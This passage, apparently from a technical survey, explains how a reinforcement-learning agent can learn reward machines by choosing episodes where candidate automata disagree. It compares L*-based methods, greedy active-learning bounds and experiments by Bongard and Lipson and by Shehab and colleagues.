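2. The candidates are rules for the reward, and the environment moves in the same way whichever of them is true. P_π(x) is therefore the same under every candidate, and the fact that x occurred reveals nothing about which one is right.
3. All the information comes from the outcome. Once x has occurred, the outcome is worth gain(x), which is the vote entropy when outcomes are reliable.
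4. Averaging over the traces gives gain(π) = Σ_x P_π(x) gain(x).

The second step assumes that the agent doesn't change its route in response to rewards during the episode. If it does, the trace depends on the true automaton, and the agent has to add up the gain reward by reward.

Suppose a policy aimed at mco produces it 60 percent of the time, and otherwise the robot slips onto the coffee machine first and produces cmo. All four candidates agree on cmo, so the policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits. A policy aimed at co succeeds 95 percent of the time and otherwise yields nothing useful, so its expected value is 0.95 × 0.811 = 0.77 bits. The robot should go for coffee alone, although co splits the candidates less evenly. The mail-first policy would be the better choice only if it produced mco more than 77 percent of the time.

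The robot can do better than either policy if it reconsiders after a slip. If it picks up coffee by accident, fetching the mail next leads to a trace on which all the candidate automata agree. Going straight to the office instead produces co, which gives 0.811 bits. If the robot can always reach the office from there, this policy gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.811 = 0.92 bits on average.

The agent can find such policies by treating the vote entropy as a reward that it earns on entering the office. In the committee's product, that reward depends only on the current state and the move, so the standard methods for finding the best policy apply. If the agent needs to limit its moves, it should compare policies by information gained per move, because a short trip for coffee may bring more per move than a long one that scores higher per episode.

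### Producing one chosen trace

Sometimes the agent does need a particular trace, for example because a learning algorithm has asked for it. Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the environment but not the reward machine. They pair each environment state with a counter i that records how many of the wanted events have occurred in the right order. For mco on 108 squares this gives 108 × 4 = 432 pairs. If a wrong event occurs, the agent resets and starts again. A program called STORM, which calculates probabilities and expected costs in random processes, then finds the best policy for one of two goals:

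- Their MAX variant looks for the policy with the highest probability α of producing the trace in one attempt. After n attempts, the chance of having seen it is 1 − (1 − α)^n. With α = 0.6, three attempts give 94 percent.
- Their MIN variant looks for the policy with the fewest expected steps until the trace appears, counting failed attempts and resets.

The route most likely to succeed can differ from the one that takes the fewest steps on average. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, a 40-step route that works 60 percent of the time needs 67 steps on average to succeed, while a 15-step route that works half the time needs 30. Rens and colleagues use MIN, which minimizes the expected number of steps, in all their experiments.

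An agent that doesn't know the environment has to learn how to produce the trace. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, turn the trace into a small reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the next event in the trace occurs. The agent then uses Q-learning with this machine to learn to produce the events in order. It keeps a second Q-table for the real task.

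With this method, the agent can earn the full reward without producing the exact sequence requested, because the small machine that Xu, Wu and colleagues define stays in its current state when an unlisted event occurs. For example, a robot that should produce mco but picks up coffee both before and after the mail earns the full reward for cmco. That trace doesn't answer the question about mco, so the agent has to keep trying. The reset that Rens and colleagues use avoids this problem.

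### Running L* with an acting agent

The best-known algorithm for querying particular traces is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given trace counts as success. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right, and the teacher answers yes or gives a counterexample, a trace on which the proposal is wrong.

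L* keeps a table of answers. Each row stands for the events so far and each column for a possible continuation. Two rows with the same entries count as the same state. In the office example, suppose that B is the true automaton. L* first proposes an automaton that never succeeds, and the teacher gives cmo as a counterexample. After that, the table grows to this:

| Pickups so far | then o | then m, o |
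|---|---|---|
| none | failure | failure |
| c | failure | success |
| cm | success | success |
| m | failure | failure |
| cc | failure | success |
| cmc | success | success |
| cmm | success | success |

The row for m matches the row for no pickups, so L* treats picking up mail first as making no progress. Each remaining row also matches one of the first three. The resulting automaton, A, has three states before the office. L* proposes A, and the teacher has to supply a counterexample such as mco.

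Filling this table takes eleven different traces, nine of which the robot hasn't run yet. Candidates A, B, C and D all give the same answer on four of the nine (cmmo, ccmo, cmcmo and cmmmo), and mco isn't among the nine. An agent choosing by disagreement would run mco first and then co, and would know after two episodes that B is right. L* chooses its queries to complete the table and does not compare candidates.

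The comparison favors the committee because the committee assumed from the start that the answer was one of four automata. L* doesn't assume this, and a trace like cmmmo lets it rule out automata outside the committee, such as one that rejects a third mail pickup. According to Xu, Wu and colleagues, L* is also guaranteed to need at most n − 1 equivalence queries and on the order of |Σ|n² + n log c membership queries for an automaton with n states and |Σ| possible events, where c is the length of the longest counterexample.

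An acting agent has no teacher, which creates two difficulties described in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021). To answer a membership query, the agent has to find actions that produce the queried trace and see what reward it gets. Nobody can answer an equivalence query, but the agent encounters counterexamples as it keeps acting. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) had already combined L* with reinforcement learning in this way. The three systems compare as follows.

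| | Gaon and Brafman | Xu, Wu and colleagues | Rens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | unknown | unknown | known |
| How the agent answers a membership query | follows the queried trace for as long as it can, then explores until the episode ends | learns a policy that earns 1 for each queried event | computes the policy with the fewest expected steps and repeats it |
| If the trace doesn't appear | records "no" after k attempts | records "no" after 500 episodes, and corrects it if the trace appears later | keeps trying |
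| How the agent looks for counterexamples | checks its stored traces, then explores | follows the policy it is learning for the current automaton | follows the best policy for the current machine, or acts at random if that policy falls short of an expert's figure |

Recording "no" for a trace that never appeared can put a false answer in the table. If a trace has a fixed 1 percent chance per episode, 500 episodes will miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but if the chance is 0.2 percent, they will miss it 37 percent of the time. The system of Xu, Wu and colleagues can correct the false answer, but only if the agent happens to produce the trace later. Rens and colleagues avoid the false "no", but their argument that repetition eventually produces the trace requires α to be above zero. Since they compute the policy in advance, a maximum of zero would show, before the agent takes a step,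 that the query is impossible.

When rewards are random, each answer takes more episodes because the agent has to produce the same trace many times, as the baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* also does. Velasquez and colleagues count how often each reward follows a trace and treat two traces as different only if the frequencies differ by more than a threshold, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. In their example, a coffee machine produces weak coffee 10 percent of the time. By their formula, the agent needs about 5,700 samples of each trace to tell a reward that always arrives from one that arrives 90 percent of the time. If the agent produces a trace on 60 percent of attempts, it would need about 9,600 episodes to collect that many samples.

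### What the experiments found

Gaon and Brafman tested L* in two settings. In the first, the agent repeatedly chose one of several actions, and the reward depended on the order of its choices, for example four uses of action 1 followed by action 3. The environment had a single state, so the agent could produce any trace it wanted. L* learned these rewards much better than EDSM, a method that infers an automaton from whatever traces the agent has collected.

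The second setting was a 5-by-5 grid in which a robot cleaned up stains and picked up fruit. Moves went in the intended direction only 60 percent of the time. When the reward was for picking up fruit after all the stains were clean, L* failed to make significant progress in 25 million steps with one of the two underlying learning algorithms. Gaon and Brafman attribute this to the small number of queried traces the agent could observe. The resulting automaton was large and fitted to the particular map. When the reward depended only on the last two moves before a pickup, L* found the best policy after about 10 million steps and EDSM did not. These results suggest that L* depends heavily on how easily the agent can produce the queried traces.

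Xu, Wu and colleagues tested their system in a 9-by-12 office grid and a 21-by-21 Minecraft-like grid, where the agent had a 5 percent chance of slipping to either side on each move. They compared it with the 2019 solver-based method of Xu, Gavran and colleagues, with a second method that learns reward machines, and with PPO2, a general deep reinforcement learning algorithm that they gave a history of past states.

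| Task | Steps until the policy was optimal | Steps allowed | Fastest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 0.2 million | 1 million | none succeeded |
| Office: b, c, a, repeated | 1.8 million | 2 million | none succeeded |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million | 6 million | 4.5 million (2019 method) |
| Minecraft: make a hammer (five events) | 0.19 million | 0.4 million | none succeeded |
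| Minecraft: make a spear (five events) | 0.17 million | 0.25 million | none succeeded |

These are averages over ten runs. According to the introduction, the system was at worst 88.8 percent faster than any rival, but the office task in the third row doesn't support this. There, 4.0 million steps is 89 percent of 4.5 million, a saving of 11 percent. The other rows are more impressive, although they show only that the rivals failed within the allowed steps, not how much slower they would have been with more.

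Rens and colleagues report that their system did significantly better than a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. The network received the number of times each past event had occurred but not the order, so it couldn't have told mc from cm, and they say they meant it only as a reasonable baseline. In a treasure-hunting grid, their agent needed 835 membership queries on average and met 509 counterexamples while using its current machine. In a 5-by-5 grid called the Cube problem, it needed 850 queries and met 248 counterexamples. A longer version of the work, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), adds a mail and doughnut delivery task, with 6,060 queries and 152 counterexamples.

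The counterexample figures seem inconsistent with the bound that Rens and colleagues use in their proof, under which L* needs no more equivalence queries than the machine has states. The treasure machine has five states. The number of membership queries is also high for such a small machine, perhaps partly because L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to its table and random exploration tends to produce long counterexamples.

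None of these experiments tests choosing episodes by disagreement. Each system keeps one automaton at a time and finds that automaton's mistakes by acting on it, so it has the bias that Parac and colleagues describe, in which a policy collects traces close to what it already does. A committee containing both A and B would find mco by searching the product of the two automata, and could then produce it with either team's method.

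### Differences that no episode can reveal

Xu, Wu and colleagues count a trace as attainable only if it also fits within the episode's length. If two candidates agree on every attainable trace, no episode can separate them, but the agent doesn't need to, because every policy earns the same reward under both. In the one-way corridor, a robot whose remaining candidates are A and B can stop testing once its search finds no attainable trace on which they disagree, and then use either one.

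Xu, Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same limit. If episodes are long enough, their agent eventually learns an automaton that matches the true one on all attainable sequences, and then an optimal policy. The episodes must last at least 2^(|M|+1) × (|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of automaton states. For 108 squares and a five-state automaton, this is about 4 × 10³³ steps, while their office experiments used episodes of 200 to 800. The product search gives an upper bound of 2,700 steps for telling apart two five-state automata on that map, so the exponential length is probably due more to the proof than to the problem.

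Unattainable traces can still increase the number of queries L* needs, because it must fill every cell of its table. Suppose the true automaton is C ("coffee only") and the robot is in the one-way corridor. The agent can't produce any trace that starts with m, so it records "no" for all of them, including mco, which would succeed under C. L* then needs an extra state for "mail came first", from which nothing succeeds, although C has only two states before the office. The extra state doesn't affect the reward, but it adds rows to the table, which require more queries. A learner that searches for automata consistent with observed traces has no such cells to fill, so it can leave these cases open.

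Whether an ordering is attainable depends on the environment as well as on the task. If someone opens a second door to the mail room, mco, for which A and B predict different rewards, becomes attainable. An agent that might later work on a different map should therefore keep both candidates and repeat the search when the map changes.

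## How many episodes does choosing by disagreement save?

In the office example, an agent that chooses by disagreement runs mco first and identifies the true automaton after two episodes. An agent that picks each trace at random from cmo, o, co, mo and mco needs 6.25 episodes on average if all four candidates are equally likely, and one that only repeats cmo never identifies the automaton. The random agent's average depends on which candidate is true. If it is C ("coffee only"), the agent has to run co, the only trace that separates C from B ("both, either order"), and drawing it takes five episodes on average. If it is D ("mail last"), the agent has to run mo, which also takes five. A ("coffee, then mail") and B each require two particular traces, and drawing both takes 7.5 episodes on average.

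The number of episodes saved depends on how the agent would otherwise have chosen episodes and on whether any episode splits the candidate automata evenly. For some sets of automata, no episode does.

### The fewest episodes that could be enough

An episode that ends in success or failure can at best halve the candidates, so identifying one of N takes at least log2 N episodes in the worst case. No strategy can average fewer episodes than the entropy of the candidates' weights in bits, which is log2 N when they are equally likely.

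Sometimes an agent can reach this limit. Eight two-state automata fit the first two episodes of the office example, so identifying one of them takes at least three more episodes, and three are enough. The agent runs co first because four of the eight automata predict that it will succeed. If co fails, the agent can identify the automaton by running mco and mmo. If co succeeds, it can do so by running cco and mo. From each of these traces, the agent learns where one transition leads.

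The limit rises quickly with the size of the automaton. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, estimate the number of automata with n states over two symbols as

2^n × n^(2n) / (n − 1)!

There are 2^n ways to mark n states as success or failure and n^(2n) ways to wire two transitions from each state. Dividing the product by (n − 1)! removes automata that differ only in the names of states other than the start. For 64 states, the base-2 logarithm of the result is 542, so a learner needs roughly 542 yes-or-no answers however well it chooses its questions.

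The competition offers a way to estimate how much choosing could save. Contestants received random strings labelled by a hidden automaton and had to predict the labels of 1,800 other strings with at least 99 percent accuracy. They could not choose the strings.

| States | Counting limit | Smallest set of random strings that a contestant solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 542 | 1,521 | 2.8 |
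| 128 | 1,211 | 7,553 | 6.2 |
| 256 | 2,676 | 19,834 | 7.4 |
| 512 | 5,862 | 60,000 | 10.2 |

Compared with the best of these passive learners, choosing strings perfectly could therefore reduce the number needed by at most a factor of about three for 64 states and ten for 512. These figures are rough because the counting limit is for exact identification, which is stricter than 99 percent accuracy, and because the organisers offered only four set sizes for each automaton, so a contestant might have managed with somewhat fewer strings. The possible saving can be much larger for an agent that would otherwise keep to one successful route.

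### What greedy splitting guarantees

Finding the strategy with the lowest average number of tests is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. An agent can instead use a greedy rule and always run the episode that splits the weight of the remaining candidates most evenly.

Dasgupta (2004), in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, proved a limit on how far this rule can fall behind. If the best possible strategy needs Q* tests on average, and w_min is the smallest weight of any candidate, the greedy rule needs on average at most

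4 Q* ln(1 / w_min)

tests. For N equally weighted candidates this is 4 Q* ln N. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose a test divides the remaining weight W into W₊, the candidates that predict success, and W₋, those that predict failure. Success has probability W₊/W and removes W₋, and failure has probability W₋/W and removes W₊. On average the test removes 2W₊W₋/W.
2. This average never rises as other tests eliminate candidates, so a test that would remove little now will not become powerful later.
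3. If every available test removed only a small amount Δ, any strategy would need about 1/Δ tests. So if the best strategy finishes in Q* tests, some test must remove about 1/Q* of the weight.
4. The greedy rule picks a test at least that good. Removing a fraction 1/Q* each time leaves (1 − 1/Q*)^t of the weight after t tests, which falls to 1/N after about Q* ln N tests.

The full proof needs a separate argument for the case in which one candidate outweighs all the others together. It also can't use information gain as its measure, because information gain can rise as candidates are eliminated. In the office example with weights that halve for each extra state, the information gain of mo rises from 0.946 bits at the start to 0.985 bits after co has failed, while the average weight it removes falls from 0.46 to 0.31.

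For a small committee, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Any episode on which the candidates disagree eliminates at least one of them, so an agent needs at most N − 1 such episodes, however it chooses them. Below about 140 candidates, Dasgupta's formula gives a higher number than that. For 1,000 candidates and a best strategy that needs ten tests, it gives 276, compared with 999.

The greedy rule can also do badly because it ignores how one test changes the value of the next. Dasgupta constructs sets of N equally likely candidates for which it needs more tests than the best strategy by a factor that grows like log N / log log N. The gap can be far larger when the weights are unequal. In one construction, with 2n + 1 candidates and weights from 1/2 down to 1/2^(n+1), the best strategy averages fewer than three tests and the greedy rule averages at least n/2, which is 50 tests for 201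 candidates. An agent that halves an automaton's weight for every extra state produces similarly spread weights, so it should not assume that the most even split is close to the best plan.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, place the result in a more general theory. They call a problem adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a test never grows as the learner gathers observations, and they show that the weight removed from a version space has this property. It follows that if an agent can run only k episodes, the greedy rule removes on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the weight that the best plan for k episodes would remove. This guarantee is useful to an agent that wants to discard most of its candidates quickly, but it gives little information about how long it will take to narrow them to one.

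According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), Golovin and Krause first claimed a general bound on the number of tests with a factor of 1 + ln Q, where Q is the total benefit the learner must reach, and later replaced that factor with its square. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) gave a factor with a single logarithm again, 4(1 + ln Q).

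Episodes also differ in length, so an agent may care more about steps than about the number of episodes. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, gives each test a weight, which here could be its number of steps. His method looks for a set of tests with low total weight that together divide the candidates into small groups, rather than picking one test at a time. It runs tests from the set until only one group remains, then repeats the process on that group. The same strategy has a total weight of at most 3.65 log2 N times the optimum in the worst case and at most 7.3 log2 N times the optimum on average.

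An agent could also use the cost to account for slips. If a trace appears on 60 percent of attempts, its cost is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 episodes. Szyfelbein also reports that, in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than log N. The exception is minimising the average number of tests when all candidates are equally likely, all tests cost the same and the number of outcomes is fixed. There, other researchers have proved that a greedy rule stays within a factor of order log N / log log N, the same rate as in Dasgupta's unfavourable example.

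### When no episode splits the candidates

All of these guarantees compare the agent with the best possible strategy, and sometimes that strategy is slow too. Suppose the robot has to make exactly ten pickups, each of coffee or mail, in one secret order before it goes to the office. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible orders. With one more candidate, under which nothing ever succeeds, the version space has 1,025 members. Each is a small automaton with at most twelve states before the office, one for each number of correct pickups from zero to ten and one for having made a mistake.

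For every order the robot could try, exactly one candidate predicts success and the other 1,024 predict failure, so a failure eliminates only one candidate. In the worst case the robot needs 1,024 episodes, whereas it would need about 10 (log2 1,025) if each episode split the remaining candidates evenly. If all the candidates are equally likely, it needs 513 episodes on average. The first episode provides an expected 0.011 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Choosing by disagreement saves nothing over trying the orders one by one, because every untried order causes the same amount of disagreement.

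In other problems, only a few candidates are hard to identify. In Dasgupta's example, a straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones among m points on a circle. If the line cuts off only one point or none, the learner may have to ask about all m points. But most lines cut off many points, so a line chosen at random takes only about log m questions on average. In the ten-pickup task, every candidate other than "nothing succeeds" accepts a single trace, so averaging doesn't help.

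The case also shows why the guarantee that Freund and colleagues prove for query by committee requires every selected question to have an expected gain above a fixed number of bits, g. The number of labels the learner needs is then at most

(10(d + 1) / g) × ln(4m / δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination, m is a bound on the number of random inputs the learner examines, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For one family of geometric rules, the gain g is provably at least 0.67 bits in any number of dimensions. In the ten-pickup task, d is 1 and g is 0.011 bits. With a tolerated error and a failure chance of 5 percent each, the formula gives about 42,000 labels, although only 1,024 traces are worth testing. The formula's constants are loose, since it gives about 560 labels even for a gain of 0.67 bits,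 but the bound grows at least in proportion to 1/g.

Their guarantee concerns prediction error on random inputs, which is a poor measure for this robot. Among random orders of ten pickups, the rule "nothing ever succeeds" is right 1,023 times out of 1,024. A learner could adopt this rule at once and predict almost perfectly, but a robot that followed it would earn no reward.

Rewards for partial progress would remove the difficulty. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each correct pickup until the first mistake, the first missing reward shows which pickup was wrong. Since there are only two kinds of pickup, the robot then knows the right one, and it learns the whole order in at most ten episodes.

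### An experiment with 3,720 random automata

Most tasks lie between the even splits of the office example and the ten-pickup task. In 2005, Bongard and Lipson measured how well choosing by disagreement works on automata that accept different shares of strings. Their targets, the hidden automata that the program has to learn, read strings made from two symbols.

The program keeps two evolving collections, one of candidate automata and one of strings:

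1. It starts with the label of one random string.
2. It evolves candidate automata in two separate populations. It scores each candidate by the share of labelled strings it gets right, copies better candidates over worse ones, and changes a random transition in each copy. Between two equally accurate candidates, it prefers the one that uses fewer states.
3. It takes the best automaton from each population. These two form the committee, and because the populations never mix, the two are less likely to be near copies of each other.
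4. It evolves a population of strings in the same way, and a string scores well if the two automata disagree about it.
5. It asks the target for the label of the best string, adds the answer to its data and returns to the second step.

Bongard and Lipson compared this program with three others that learned from random strings. One was the same program without the search for disagreement. Another was Lucas and Reynolds's evolutionary method, which searches for automata differently. The third was evidence-driven state merging, which Rodney Price used to win the Abbadingo competition. As Lang and colleagues describe it, state merging starts with a large tree that reproduces every labelled string. It then merges pairs of states whose labels don't conflict, beginning with the pair with the most matching labels, until no merge is possible.

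All four methods received the same number of labels, from about 1 to 20 percent of the strings up to a fixed length. The targets were random automata of four sizes.

| Target states | Number of targets | Labels per run | Result for choosing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 2 to 50 | better than all three others |
| 8 | 1,200 | 10 to 204 | about level with Lucas and Reynolds |
| 16 | 1,200 | 40 to 818 | about level with Lucas and Reynolds |
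| 32 | 120 | 163 to 3,276 | about level with state merging |

The most informative comparison is with the program's own random-string version, because only the choice of strings differs. The random-string version did worse than the other three methods at every size above four states. It was also less likely than the version that chose by disagreement to find an automaton that labelled every string correctly. Bongard and Lipson conclude that their evolutionary search was weaker than that of Lucas and Reynolds. Choosing strings by disagreement made up for that weakness, and with a better search the program might have clearly outperformed the other methods.

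In one illustrated run with an eight-state target, the program that chose by disagreement had a perfect automaton after 93 labels, while the random-string version had none after 100. The main experiment doesn't show how many labels the choice saved, because it fixed the number of labels and compared accuracy. Even when choosing by disagreement, the program needed far more labels than the counting limit for large targets. For 32 states the limit is about 240, but no run produced a perfect automaton with fewer than 1,146 labels.

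State merging improved relative to the other methods as the target automata grew. Bongard and Lipson attributed part of this to how they generated the benchmark's random automata. They used the competition's standard method, which marks each state as accepting or rejecting with equal probability. Large automata generated this way accept about half of all strings, and state merging works best on such balanced targets.

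They therefore generated 15 new targets with 8, 16 or 32 states that accepted 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of strings, and ran both methods 30 times on each target for each number of labels. On the 16-state targets that accepted 10 or 20 percent of strings, choosing by disagreement was clearly better once more than 8 percent of the strings were labeled. On the 32-state targets, it was clearly better once more than 4 percent were labeled, except on the target that accepted 40 percent of strings, where state merging was strongest. The program was too slow to run on the 32-state targets with more than 6 percent of the strings labeled, because its running time grows with the square of the number of labels.

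The largest reported difference is for an eight-state target that accepted 10 percent of strings. With 204 labels, the program that chose by disagreement reached an average accuracy of 93 percent, and state merging reached 62 percent. Rejecting every string would be right about 90 percent of the time on this target, so state merging did much worse than this rule and choosing by disagreement did only slightly better. The 31-point difference also reflects both how the methods build automata and how they get their strings. Bongard and Lipson did not report results for their own program with random strings on these unbalanced targets.

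### Why disagreement finds the rare outcome

Random strings rarely show what an unbalanced automaton accepts. Bongard and Lipson cite a standard test language that contains 2.4 percent of strings, for which a learner would need about 4,167 random strings to collect 100 accepted ones. Similarly, an agent whose task seldom succeeds by accident would need many random episodes to collect successful ones.

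Their program finds accepted strings without rewarding rarity, because the two committee members can disagree only if one of them predicts acceptance, and once the members are fairly accurate, that prediction is often right. This explanation holds only under one more condition, which a small calculation shows.

Suppose the target accepts 10 percent of strings and that each committee member also predicts acceptance for 10 percent, though not always for the right ones. Let a be the share of accepted strings that a member misses. To keep its total at 10 percent, it must wrongly accept a/9 of the rejected strings, because there are nine times as many of them. If the two members make their mistakes independently, they disagree about an accepted string with probability 2a(1 − a) and about a rejected one with probability 2(a/9)(1 − a/9). With a = 0.3, these are 0.42 and 0.064. Among the strings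 that cause disagreement, the share that the target accepts is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.064) = 0.42.

Accepted strings would therefore make up 42 percent of the program's questions instead of 10 percent, and this share approaches one half as the members become more accurate. If the members misclassified accepted and rejected strings at the same rate, only 10 percent of the disputed strings would be accepted, no more than in a random sample. The gain depends on the members predicting the rare outcome about as often as it occurs.

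Real committee members learn from the same labels, so both may miss the same accepted strings and therefore not disagree about them. The measured labels still fit the explanation, since on the 32-state targets the strings the program chose by disagreement had a more even mix of labels than random strings did.

Until the program has seen both an accepted and a rejected string, it has little basis for useful disagreement, so it has to find the first accepted string by choosing almost at random. In the ten-pickup task, the whole difficulty is finding that first success. In the office example, the robot already had one success and one failure, so its candidates could disagree from the beginning.

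### An experiment with an expert's policy

The 2026 experiments by Shehab and colleagues use reward machines, but the learner watches an expert instead of acting and earning rewards itself. Each question is whether the expert would choose its next actions with the same probabilities after two different histories (sequences of grid squares) that end on the same square. The learner has to infer both the labelling function and the reward machine.

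The learner starts with every history up to some short length, and a solver lists the machines that fit them. The learner takes a random sample of these machines as its committee and queries the 250 pairs of longer histories that split the committee most evenly. It then passes the answers to the solver, lengthens the histories by one step, and repeats until only one machine remains, apart from versions that differ only in the names of states and events.

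Both tasks take place on a 4-by-4 grid on which the robot sometimes slips. In the first, it has to visit a pickup square and a drop-off square in turn and avoid four danger squares. More than 150,000 solutions fitted the initial histories of up to three steps, and Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them. They ran 15 trials. With a committee of 100, every trial reached the correct machine by a history length of 12 steps. With a committee of 50, this took until 18 steps. A baseline that queried random pairs had produced no useful constraint by 20 steps.

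In the second task, the robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order. Histories of up to six steps left 1,152 solutions, and the goal was to narrow these to the 36 that describe the correct machine under different names. Of 30 trials, 29 reached that goal by 13 steps with a committee of 200, and 25 did with a committee of 100. The random baseline still had 378 solutions on average.

The fall from 1,152 solutions to 36 is a factor of 32, or 5 bits, but the learner was allowed far more than five questions (250 for each of seven lengths, or 1,750 in total). One reason for the gap is that an answer of "same behaviour" eliminates nothing in this setting. Another is that the learner picks 250 pairs at once without updating the committee, so many of the top pairs may split it in the same way. The experiment shows that choosing by disagreement beats choosing at random under the same procedure, but not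 how few questions would have been enough.

Shehab and colleagues also measured computing time on the patrol task and compared it with that of a learner that used every history up to nine steps. The times are averages over ten trials.

| | Every history up to 9 steps | Selected histories up to 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
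| Memory for these pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Time to find the pairs | 27 s | 1,128 s |
| Time in the solver | 7,159 s | 2,417 s |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Memory for the pairs fell by a factor of about 170, but total time fell only by a factor of two. The solver spent 2,350 of its 2,417 seconds on the first problem, which included every history up to six steps. After that, the solver needed about 67 seconds, while the search for informative pairs took 1,128. Even if that search took no time, the first problem would limit the speed-up to about threefold. The memory reduction also depends on how the full comparison works. Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only 5,000 randomly chosen pairs for each final square, and a program could draw such a sample without first storing all 414 million pairs.

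The learner has exact access to the expert's action probabilities after any history. In practice, an observer would have to estimate these probabilities from many demonstrations, so each question could require many observed episodes. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and not yet a practical system.

### From answers to an agent's own episodes

Neither experiment had a reinforcement-learning agent choose its own episodes by disagreement. Bongard and Lipson counted labels for strings that their program could submit freely, and Shehab and colleagues reported numbers of candidates, seconds and gigabytes. The number of episodes saved also depends on how often an agent would produce an informative trace anyway and how hard it is to produce one on purpose.

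Suppose an agent has two candidates left, and let q be the probability that an ordinary episode produces a trace that distinguishes them. If it simply carries on, it waits 1/q episodes on average. If it aims for a distinguishing trace, it needs 1/α attempts, where α is its chance of success per attempt, plus L episodes to learn how to produce the trace in the first place. Aiming saves episodes only if

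L + 1/α < 1/q.

If q is 1 percent and α is 60 percent, the agent on average waits 100 episodes or makes 1.7 attempts. An agent that knows its environment can compute the policy in advance, so L is zero and it saves about 98 episodes. An agent that needs 300 episodes of practice to learn the route would do better to wait. If q is 0.1 percent, the average wait is 1,000 episodes, so practicing takes fewer episodes than waiting.

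L can be large, and Xu, Wu and colleagues allow up to 500 episodes for each queried trace. But L should fall as the agent gains experience, because a robot that has learned to reach the mail room for one test can reuse that skill in the next. Experience also tends to lower q, because the candidates that survive many ordinary episodes are the ones that agree on ordinary traces. So the longer an agent has been learning, the more episodes it stands to save by aiming for a disagreement.

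## What does it cost to keep a set of candidates?

The office example started with four given candidates. A real learner has to find its own among all the automata that its cap on states allows, and they have to differ enough for their disagreement to be informative. Finding them takes computing time, which is justified only if it saves enough episodes.

### How many automata there are

The earlier counting formula extends from two events to k: there are 2^n × n^(kn) automata with n numbered states. With three events the numbers are:

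| States | Automata with numbered states | Different rules they can express |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 114 |
| 3 | 157,464 | 42,042 |
| 4 | 268,435,456 | at most about 44.7 million |

The first two entries in the last column come from *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024). Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit derive the third, an upper bound, in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata* by dividing the middle-column entry by (n − 1)! to remove renumbered copies of the same automaton.

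Renumbering explains only part of the gap. Many automata have states that no trace reaches, or two states that behave identically, so a smaller automaton could express the same rule. Such rules have far more copies than the others. Of the 157,464 three-state automata, 24,894 express "nothing ever succeeds", while exactly two express any given rule that needs three states.

The office example has fewer candidates because the event o always ends the episode, so only c and m need transitions between states. There are still 5,832 three-state automata, and 972 of them fit the robot's first two episodes (cmo succeeded and o failed).

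### Finding even one can be slow

Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most n states fits a given set of labelled strings. Nobody knows a method that finds such an automaton quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a smallest consistent automaton is therefore NP-hard, and Xu and colleagues note that this is also true for reward machines. The problem stays NP-hard even if the learner sees the label of every prefix of a single string. Ulyantsev and colleagues also cite a proof that no fast method can guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed polynomial of the minimum, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

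The cap on states causes the difficulty. Without a cap, a learner can build a tree with a branch for every observed trace. The tree reproduces all the observed outcomes but predicts nothing about other traces.

In practice, learners translate the question into a logical formula and pass the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make it true. With 50 labelled strings for each state of the target, the best version of Ulyantsev and colleagues' method took an average of 80 seconds to find a smallest automaton with 10 states and 903 seconds to find one with 20.

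A learner that wants several candidates forbids the automaton it has just found and asks again. Unless it also fixes how the states are numbered, the solver can return each 12-state automaton about 40 million times under different numberings. Ulyantsev and colleagues require the states to appear in the order in which a breadth-first search reaches them, which leaves one copy of each. They then timed a search for every smallest automaton, for targets with 12 states:

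| Labelled strings | Restarting the solver after each automaton | Letting the solver continue |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,051 s | 63 s |
| 120 | 39 s | 13 s |
| 300 | 29 s | 26 s |

The search is slowest when there are few labels, because many automata then fit them. This is also when an agent has the most to gain from comparing the candidates. These times cover only automata of the smallest size, and allowing one more state adds a much larger set.

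### Filling a committee from a solver

A learner rarely needs the complete list, so it can stop the solver once it has enough candidates. But the first solutions found are not a random sample, because a solver that continues from its last solution tends to find another one nearby, which may differ in only a transition or two. In their pickup task, Shehab and colleagues drew committees from the 10,000 solutions they had kept. If these were the first that the solver found, the committees had the same bias.

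Rules that shorten the list of candidates can introduce a worse bias. If no observed string uses a transition, that transition can lead to any state. To avoid listing all the variants, Ulyantsev and colleagues make every unused transition a loop, so an untested event changes nothing. This is sensible for counting solutions, but it removes the disagreements that an agent needs to test.

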